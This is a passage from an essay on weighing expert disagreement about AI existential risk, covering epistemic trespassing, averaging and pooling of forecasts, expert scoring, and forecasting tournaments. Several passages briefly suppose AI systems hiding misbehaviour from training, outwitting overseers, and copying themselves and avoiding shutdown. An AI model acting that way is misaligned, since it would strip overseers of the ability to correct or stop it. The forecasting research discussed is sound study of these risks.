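If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 80%. The same holds if Y follows X 40% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Y's agreement is informative only as far as Y might have caught X's mistake. If Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, the ratio is 1.5, and the listener should move to odds of 6 to 1, or 86%.

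Y could gain that ability by running a separate experiment, or by testing X's reasons against objections that X never considered. So people who have all read the same books can still provide some independent evidence if they argue with one another, as rationalists do. But the calculation also applies to selection. People who join the AI-safety field because they already think AI is dangerous would mostly think so whether or not it was true, so counting them adds little evidence. The same applies to the contributors to a book on AI hype.

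Goldman infers that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. Levy points out that this is hard to judge from outside a field. Scientists constantly and rightly depend on each other. For example, a biologist who doesn't specialize in evolutionary theory accepts it partly on trust. Telling healthy dependence from groupthink takes detailed knowledge of the field.

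### Trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing*, by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), set the agenda for the debate about experts who make claims outside their own field. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace activism and then claimed that enormous doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim, found no such benefit, and were then accused of fraud.

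According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Many questions are "hybridized", meaning that they require evidence or skills from more than one field. Working out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A question can be hybridized even if only one field is working on it. By this standard, whether AI will disempower humanity is a hybridized question, and it doesn't belong to computer scientists or rationalists just because they studied it first.

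Ballantyne argues that experts who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a good defence. One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as an astronomer could fairly say of astrology. But outsiders dismiss fields too easily, and showing that a field is worthless usually takes a lot of knowledge of it. Another is that their own evidence settles the question, but then they need to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.

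The defence he takes most seriously is that skills carry over from one field to another. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century. In an experiment published in 1941, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed its depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it. Skills often fail to carry over to less similar tasks. Children in Brazil who could work out prices while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

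A study of historians by the psychologist Samuel Wineburg is more relevant to AI. He gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians from other specialities still did better than the students. This suggests that some skill in handling sources carries over to other specialities, at least within a discipline. Ballantyne adds that a trespasser needs the other field's evidence as well as skill.

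Ballantyne recommends that trespassers either learn the other field or give confident answers only to narrower questions. They can also make conditional claims of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows". Carlsmith's list of premises makes this fairly easy. A machine-learning researcher can estimate how often training hides misbehaviour and leave political scientists to judge how governments would react. But Ballantyne warns that the narrower question may also span several fields. Carlsmith's alignment premise does, because it is partly about what companies will be willing to release.

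This call for modesty counts against low estimates of AI risk as much as high ones. A researcher who says 50% while knowing little history should be less sure, and so should a historian who says 1% while knowing little about machine learning. If each moves toward the other's estimate, the historian's goes up, but modesty alone doesn't determine who should move further.

DiPaolo (2021), in *What’s wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, asks for an account that also covers trespassers who don't admit they are trespassing. These trespassers probably do the most harm. Levy credits DiPaolo with the point that experts' status gives undeserved weight to their opinions outside their field. If a famous computer scientist and a bus driver make the same mistake about how parliaments will respond to AI, the computer scientist will mislead more people.

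### Squatters and questions that nobody owns

The LessWrong post *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* argues that Ballantyne's standard is too strict. It objects that his evidence on skill transfer comes mainly from decades-old psychology, a field with a replication crisis, and that a trespasser's track record need not come from the new field. For example, a classical pianist who has never played jazz might have a long record of picking up new styles by ear. Similarly, someone who understands statistics and experimental design could, with a little background reading, interpret most social science and some medicine correctly. The writer still calls trespassing a trap worth avoiding and admits that he may be overrating his own skills for the reasons Ballantyne gives.

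The pianist is a good comparison for rationalists, whose claim to competence rests largely on general reasoning skill. That claim needs evidence of success in unfamiliar fields, which forecasting tournaments can provide. The claim about social science is weaker, because statistical training helps a reader find faults in a study of coups but not identify the coups it left out.

The economist Noah Smith objected to the idea of guarding borders between fields. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on his blog Noahpinion, he asks who decides which experts own a question. Smith argues that in practice, expert communities consist of people who recognise one another as experts, and that such a community can occupy a question it answers badly, which he calls squatting. String theorists, for example, enjoyed great acclaim while repeatedly promising that their theory would become testable.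 The "freshwater" school of macroeconomists cited one another's models and won Nobel prizes, but according to Smith the models bore little resemblance to reality, and the school gave very bad advice after the 2008 financial crisis.

Smith also thinks trespassers can push a field to improve, as he believes Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. In his view, they feel less pressure to conform and have different ideas. He cites a study that asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough for people to wear. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own.

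However, a novel solution may be wrong, and that matters more for predicting a catastrophe than for designing a knee pad, because a roofer with a bad design finds out as soon as someone tries it on. Smith's other examples support listening to people in adjacent fields more than to complete outsiders. By his account, it was mostly scholars in adjacent fields who exposed the weaknesses of string theory and freshwater economics, though it mattered that they did so in public. The equivalent for AI risk might be a political scientist who has spent a year learning how language models work, or an AI researcher who has spent a year studying arms control.

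The charge of squatting can be made against either side of the AI dispute. AI-safety researchers may have occupied the question of how societies will respond to AI, and critics may say that historians haven't occupied it because so few of them have tried to answer it. But no field owns the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, so everyone who answers it is trespassing, including people who say it won't. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions cannot be answered without trespassing, and suggests that nobody should trespass alone. A trespasser has better reason to believe an answer if a colleague from the other field has tested it and found it sound.

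That colleague will be useful only if the trespasser knows when to listen. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that this is not enough. Trespassers also need a good sense of whom to defer to and how, which includes taking the shape of the other field's debates very seriously. Whether an author has that sense is a more useful test of AI-safety writing than the author's degree. An author who cites one historian may look well read, but fails the test if they don't know that most historians of the period reject that historian's thesis.

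### What averaging does

A reader who cannot decide between experts can average their estimates. An exact formula shows when this helps:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the guesses

The spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose the truth is 30 and three people guess 20, 40 and 60. Their mean is 40, which is off by 10, so its squared error is 100. Their individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The guesses lie 20, 0 and 20 from their mean, so the spread is (400 + 0 + 400) ÷ 3, or 266.7. Subtracting the spread from the average individual squared error gives 366.7 − 266.7 = 100, the squared error of the mean.

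The formula holds for any set of guesses. Each guess's distance from the truth is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the guesses' distances from their own mean add up to zero. Since the spread cannot be negative, the mean guess's squared error is never larger than the group's average squared error. The mean may still be no better than the best member's guess, and here it only ties with the guesses of 20 and 40.

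Outsiders help most when their mistakes offset the insiders' mistakes. Disagreement is not valuable in itself. If a fourth person guesses 100, the spread rises to 875, but the mean moves to 55 and its squared error rises to 625. If the fourth person instead guesses 0, which is as far below the truth as the guess of 60 is above it, the mean is exactly 30. Offsetting errors are also one reason that combined epidemic forecasts during the pandemic were usually more accurate than most of the individual models they combined.

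When people's errors are correlated, adding more of them achieves little. Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of this many independent experts:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.3, a hundred experts count as 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. Even a million count as no more than 1 ÷ 0.3, also about 3.3.

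This lets us estimate how much outsiders add. With a hundred AI researchers and *r* at 0.3, adding ten more researchers raises the effective number of independent experts by less than 0.01. Adding ten historians instead would raise it by 2.7, to about 6, if their errors correlated at 0.3 with each other but not at all with the researchers' errors. If the historians' typical error were twice as large as the researchers', they would add only about 0.7, still roughly a hundred times what ten more AI researchers would add.

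These gains depend on how the reader weights the groups. In a plain average of all 110 people, the ten equally accurate historians have so little influence that the total reaches only about 3.9. To get 6, the reader must weight the two groups by their effective sizes, which gives ten historians nearly as much influence as a hundred AI researchers. The correlations are invented, because nobody has a good measurement of *r* for AI risk, and historians who learned about AI from the same few popular books would share some of the researchers' errors. The calculation also assumes that neither group leans consistently in one direction. If historians routinely underestimate new technologies, consulting more of them won't correct the bias.

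### Can diversity beat ability?

People who want more disciplines in a debate often cite a stronger result. In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page simulated teams searching for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points. Each solver checked the points at three fixed distances ahead, moved whenever one had a higher value, and stopped when none did. The next member then continued from there. Teams of randomly chosen solvers tended to do better than teams of the best individual solvers. The best solvers used similar distances and got stuck in the same places.

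Hong and Page also proved a theorem about teams chosen from a very large population of problem solvers. It assumes that no single solver always finds the best answer, but that for every other answer, at least one type of solver can find an improvement. As the population grows, a team of the top performers fills up with copies of the single best solver, who all get stuck on the same answers. A large enough random team includes every type of solver, so whenever the team hasn't reached the best answer, at least one member can improve on what it has.

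In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that the theorem was false as stated and needed another assumption. Her more important objection was that the corrected version is close to trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that the random team will find the best answer and that the team of copies sometimes won't, so the conclusion follows almost at once and we learn nothing from it about real groups. Defenders can reply that simple models often clarify an idea, and it is sensible to think that able people with the same methods get stuck in the same places. But the theorem isn't evidence that a mixed panel would judge AI risk better than a panel of specialists.

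It also fits the AI dispute badly because Hong and Page's solvers all recognise a better answer when they reach it. If a historian puts the risk at 1% and an AI researcher puts it at 50%, the panel has no such way to tell which estimate is better. Diversity is more likely to help with tasks where people can check a suggestion, such as finding an overlooked way for an AI system to acquire money, or a law that already forbids it.

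### Pooling probabilities

Combining the historian's 1% with the researcher's 50% requires a rule. The simple average is 25.5%. Another common rule is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying 1/99 by 1 and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.1, or a probability of about 9%. Neither rule is wrong, but the simple average gives a risk nearly three times as high.

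| Estimates | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% and 50% | 25.0% | 1.0% |

When the historian's estimate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the simple average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of nine. One high estimate therefore keeps the simple average high, however confident everyone else is that the risk is low. With the geometric mean, one person who carelessly writes 0.0001% can greatly lower the combined estimate.

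The choice between the rules depends on what the disagreement is about. If one of the two experts has the right picture of the world, and each is equally likely to be right, the probability is the simple average, 25.5%. The simple average suits a dispute about whether AI systems will have goals of their own, where a mixture of the two views may not describe anything real. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are giving rough readings of the same evidence. It also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after someone pools their estimates. If a new finding triples the odds of catastrophe, that result is 23%. The simple average gives 39% if the experts update first and 51% if someone pools their estimates first.

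Both rules can produce estimates that are too moderate. If two experts each reach 80% from separate evidence, either rule gives an average of 80%, but Goldman's calculation shows that their combined evidence may justify 94%. Anyone who publishes a pooled probability of AI catastrophe should therefore also report the rule and the individual estimates.

### Scoring forecasts and weighting forecasters

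Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are much better than others. Researchers need a score to find out who is better, and the most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The original version of the score adds up the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles these figures, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

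Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so will score 0.16 on average, while claiming certainty would give a worse average of 0.20. The score also depends on more than calibration. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but one who can tell the wet days from the dry ones does much better.

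Brier scores are not very informative about rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters judge a hundred different dangers. One gives each a 1% chance, the other gives each 5%, and one of the hundred occurs. Their average scores are 0.0099 and 0.0115, a tiny difference given that their estimates differ fivefold. A score on a single question is even less informative. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2070, a historian who said 1% will score far better than a researcher who said 50%, but even if 50% was the right probability, there would be no catastrophe about half the time.

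Forecasters often answer numerical questions with a range. Interval coverage is the share of these ranges that contain the true answer, so if a forecaster is 90% confident in each range, coverage should be about 90%. Coverage can mislead in small samples, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 90% ranges for 20 unrelated questions still has about a 13% chance of missing at least four. It is also easy to manipulate, since a forecaster could reach 90% by giving absurdly wide ranges for 18 questions and absurdly narrow ones for the other two. Researchers therefore also look at the width of the ranges.

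Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk at Delft University of Technology, used these ideas to develop a method for weighting experts, which he described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert first answers test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. The experts then use the same format to answer the questions the organisers want to resolve.

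Cooke scores each expert for statistical accuracy and for informativeness. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect about one true answer to fall below the range they gave, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would depart from this pattern by at least as much as the expert did. Under the usual approximation, an expert with two answers below the range, eight in each part and two above scores about 0.62. An expert with five in each of the four places, and so half outside the range, scores about 0.0001. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if accuracy falls below a cutoff. Accuracy scores vary so much more than informativeness scores that narrow ranges can rarely make up for overconfidence.

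The method gives no weight to fame or seniority and turns Goldman's advice about track records into a procedure. Researchers have applied it to volcanoes, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets, where they can find test questions that resemble the ones they want answered. For example, an ice-sheet specialist can first estimate measurements from recent decades, then sea-level rise over the next century.

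There are no past AI catastrophes to draw test questions from, so the organisers would have to use substitutes, and their choice could decide which experts get the most weight. Questions about computing costs and benchmark scores would favour the AI researcher, while questions about how quickly governments have regulated dangerous products would favour the historian. Neither set tests whether a person can predict what happens once AI systems can outwit the people overseeing them. One remedy is to split the argument into Carlsmith's premises and weight the experts separately for each, so that the historian's test results affect only the premises about institutions. This would work fairly well for the early premises, but for disempowerment the organisers would still have to assume that people who predict ordinary politics well can also predict politics after a trillion-dollar AI disaster.

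## Forecasting tournaments that compare specialists with generalists

The most direct way to test whether specialists predict better than other people is to give both groups the same questions and see whose forecasts are more accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for politics and economics in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and much of the modern doubt about specialists' forecasts goes back to his results. The project ran for almost twenty years. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he collected 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each.

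The economist John Kay summarised the results in a newspaper column. The experts did slightly better than random guessing but worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Well-read amateurs did almost as well as the experts, and much better than undergraduates who had seen only a one-page summary of the issues. More famous experts tended to do worse. The blogger Jason Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, objects to the common summary that experts are terrible forecasters, since other people were worse. Some knowledge of a subject helped a lot, but a great deal of knowledge helped only slightly more. If the same holds for AI risk, an AI researcher needs to read a fair amount of political history but may not need a historian's training.

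Forecasters' accuracy varied with their style of thinking, but not consistently with their political views or optimism. People who combine many smaller ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, forecast better than people who explain most things with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs. Critics of AI safety could fairly ask whether someone who interprets every new AI system through one theory of misalignment is a hedgehog, but someone who interprets them all through the history of electricity may be one too.

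Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* points out that Tetlock's experts worked alone, which is not the best way to forecast, and that formal statistical models beat all of them. In later tournaments, Tetlock put forecasters into teams and identified the superforecasters. The superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions about politics and economics that resolved within about two years.

### Specialists and superforecasters on extinction

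From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Most of the experts worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first forecast alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members argued and forecast again.

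The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They could not wait until 2100 to reward the long-range forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the most accurate predictions earned the highest scores.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

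| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Follow-up survey: AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Follow-up survey: extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Follow-up survey: extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The follow-up survey reached only some of the participants, which is why its estimate for 2100 differs from the tournament's. Its conditional questions also used a looser definition of extinction. But the survey helps explain why the two groups disagree. With no assumption about AGI, the experts' median is about nine times the superforecasters'. If both groups assume AGI by 2070, it is six times as high, and if they also look ahead to 2200, it is slightly more than twice as high. So the superforecasters'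 low estimate for this century comes partly from doubt that AGI will arrive soon enough and partly from doubt that it would cause extinction quickly.

Many of their other doubts concerned Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. Several teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be logistically very hard, that people would defend themselves, that regulation would work, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. The last point matters a lot for the extinction question because the organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. It matters much less for existential risk, since millions of people could survive and still have permanently lost control. An expert and a superforecaster could agree about that future and still give very different answers to the extinction question.

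The experts' higher figure does not come only from their knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but in relative terms they were almost as far apart on extinction from nuclear war. A reader's comment on the announcement gives the medians for nuclear extinction as 0.55% for nuclear experts and 0.074% for superforecasters, a ratio of about seven. Nuclear experts study armies and governments, so a lack of political knowledge is unlikely to explain their pessimism. They may have chosen their field because the danger worried them, or the superforecasters may underrate disasters that have never happened.

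The sample of experts was also unusual. About 42% had attended an effective-altruist meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out, while a fifth of superforecasters did. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers may have been more worried than their colleagues to begin with. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* suspects that the median risk estimate among all AI experts would be lower. The same commenter warns against treating the superforecasters as representative of good forecasters generally, since Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, had published much higher estimates of AI risk that September.

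Question wording is another reason to be careful with the small numbers. The institute also asked members of the public about extinction, and their answers were about a million times lower when they gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they gave percentages. An institute employee thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants much less, because the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. Even a small fraction of that effect would be larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

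Superforecasters and experts both wanted more work on AI risk, however probable they thought it was. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of a hundred new researchers, among existential risks. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first in their final answers. A person can therefore think AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons and still think that too few people are working on it.

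### Months of argument and almost no agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and prizes for persuasion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear that the results would later embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

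The format may be partly to blame. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant said they had never changed their mind in a comment thread where people reply at different times, and had wanted to set up calls instead. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by the time they came.

Reciprocal scoring may be a weak guide to which side to trust. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. The top-scoring superforecasters gave 0.088%. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts. Both groups predicted the experts' views about equally well. A high score may therefore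 reflect knowledge of what superforecasters think, which is weak evidence about what AI will do.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Among the 22 participants, everyone concerned about AI was a domain expert, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20%, and the sceptics' as 0.12%. The gap is much wider than in the tournament because these figures cover more than extinction and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly.

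The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A good crux needs an outcome that is reasonably likely and would change people's forecasts a lot. Suppose a sceptic would go from 0.12% to 1% on seeing such a system. That is an eightfold increase, but it is still 19 percentage points short of 20%. Participants' answers implied that even one of the strongest cruxes would narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one point.

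The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer in their longer-term forecasts. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and wanted strong evidence before accepting that AI was an exception. In the tournament's follow-up survey, the gap also shrank as the period got longer.

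The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information did not cause the disagreement, because if it had, so much exposure to new facts and opposing views would have changed more minds. His conclusion counts against the claim that AI-safety researchers would worry less if they knew more. But the people who exchanged arguments were mainly AI specialists and generalist forecasters. A historian of industrialisation might have told both groups something new about how fast societies change, and the study doesn't show how either group would have reacted.

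### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers (the larger number counts each date and variant separately). In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers compare those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; QuALITY, questions about long passages of text; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

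| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, though not well. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would give a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% would give 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The gap is clearer in the probabilities themselves, since the experts thought the result was 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. The four outcomes weren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected, which raised performance on all four together. The evidence is therefore closer to a single ratio of between two and four in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes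 were independent.

Generalists did better in earlier contests. Grey and Segerie describe how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked forecasters in 2021 to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The forecasters guessed too low. They did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts guessed even lower. So specialists have not consistently beaten generalists at predicting AI, and both groups have underestimated its progress.

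The experts in the tournament forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but they did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may come from general optimism about new technology as much as from knowledge of AI.

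The groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. An educated sample of the public did much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This resembles Tetlock's earlier result, in which informed people did much better than uninformed ones, but specialists did little better than other informed people.

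Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Someone choosing a panel would have gained much more accuracy from combining forecasts than from choosing between specialists and superforecasters.

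The correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates of risk was close to zero for every danger, so these scores don't settle the argument about extinction. A score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero, so there may be a modest relationship that the data can't reveal. For now, neither sceptics nor people worried about AI can claim that better forecasters agree with them. The forecasters' underestimates of benchmark progress are evidence about how soon companies might build powerful systems, but they are little evidence about whether governments could control them.

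### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI in monthly rounds that will continue through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. The median expert expected a lot from AI, including a 60% chance that by 2040 it would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. But the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

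Murphy and colleagues also measured how much the experts disagreed. About half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty, and the rest came from differences between experts. Someone who consults a single expert therefore sees only about half of that variation, even if the expert is honest about their uncertainty.

The panel also provides some direct evidence on whether discipline matters. According to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts were statistically small. The public expected less progress than the experts on about 70% of comparable questions, and superforecasters were slightly more conservative than the experts. If economists and policy specialists saw AI very differently from the people who build it, their forecasts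 should have shown some sign of this. However, these economists and policy specialists already knew enough about AI to qualify as experts on it, so their errors may be correlated with the computer scientists'.

Early results suggest that the panel is underestimating AI progress, as the forecasters of 2022 did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute commented that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" the progress of leading systems. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores on newer sets could be lower.

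Forecasts of AGI are harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition: AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who had been much more doubtful about AI in 2022.

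The experts have underestimated benchmark scores, but that alone doesn't justify moving these dates earlier. A system can do very well on a benchmark long before it can replace a good lawyer or hospital manager, and the definition requires it to do better than nearly all of them. Evidence that the experts are also wrong about AGI would have to come from work outside benchmarks.

The wording of one question also caused trouble. It described several scenarios for AI progress and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later judge that each one had come true. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that the answers were therefore not probabilities of the scenarios, and that many respondents had probably misread the question. Someone certain of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer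 20% for rapid progress. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that the error did not affect the main findings. Asking about the panel's later judgment means the answers can eventually be scored, which is hard to arrange for a vague scenario, but it would be misleading to quote them as the chance of rapid progress.

### Social scientists forecasting society

In all these studies, people predict AI or disasters. Critics of AI safety want more experts on how societies change, so it also matters how well such experts forecast social change. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) tested this in two tournaments, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*. The tournaments covered common social science topics: political polarisation, ideological preferences, life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, racial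 bias, and bias about gender and careers.

The organisers gave each team of social scientists the past data for its topic. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted forecasts for each of the next twelve months. Six months later, teams could revise their forecasts using the new data, and 120 teams took part in this second round. Grossmann and colleagues compared the results with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk, which uses the latest value as the forecast, and a straight line fitted to past data. They also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public.

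On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the simple methods or the public's combined forecasts. Comparing individual teams with a combined forecast is a little unfair, because combining forecasts cancels some errors. The comparison with the simple methods doesn't have that problem. A straight-line forecast, which uses no theory of why people become polarised, did as well on average as teams who study the subject.

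Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the topic, included more than one discipline, used simpler models and started from past data. These results give some support to the call for more disciplines, but less to inviting social scientists simply because they are social scientists. A specialist in prejudice, for example, would be forecasting outside their speciality if asked how parliaments respond to AI accidents.

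Critics could reply that forecasting is the wrong test. A historian who can't predict next year's opinion polls can still explain why governments tightened the rules for nuclear power, and the explanation may reveal a mechanism that Carlsmith left out. That is a fair reason to ask historians for mechanisms and counterexamples. But a historian's confident prediction that governments will keep AI under control is a forecast, and this study gives little reason to expect academic training to make it accurate.

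### Months, centuries and missing professions

Before the 2022 tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcomes are hard to find. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where they could learn from repeated mistakes.

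The passage of time will do little to show whether superforecasters or experts are right about the risk of extinction from AI. If the chance in a century is either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%, survival is only about 1.027 times as likely on the lower estimate (0.9962 ÷ 0.97). Survival alone would favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1 only after about 112 independent centuries with the same level of risk. So the evidence has to come from earlier steps in the argument, such as whether AI systems hide misbehaviour and how governments respond to accidents. The institute's questions for 2030 will help test forecasts about the speed of progress. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

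Another limitation is that few participants in the 2022 tournament were historians or politicians. LEAP includes policy experts, but advising on a law is different from getting it through a parliament. These studies therefore cannot show whether historians or politicians would judge AI risk better than the participants did. The superforecasters are a poor substitute, since they were not chosen for their knowledge of history.

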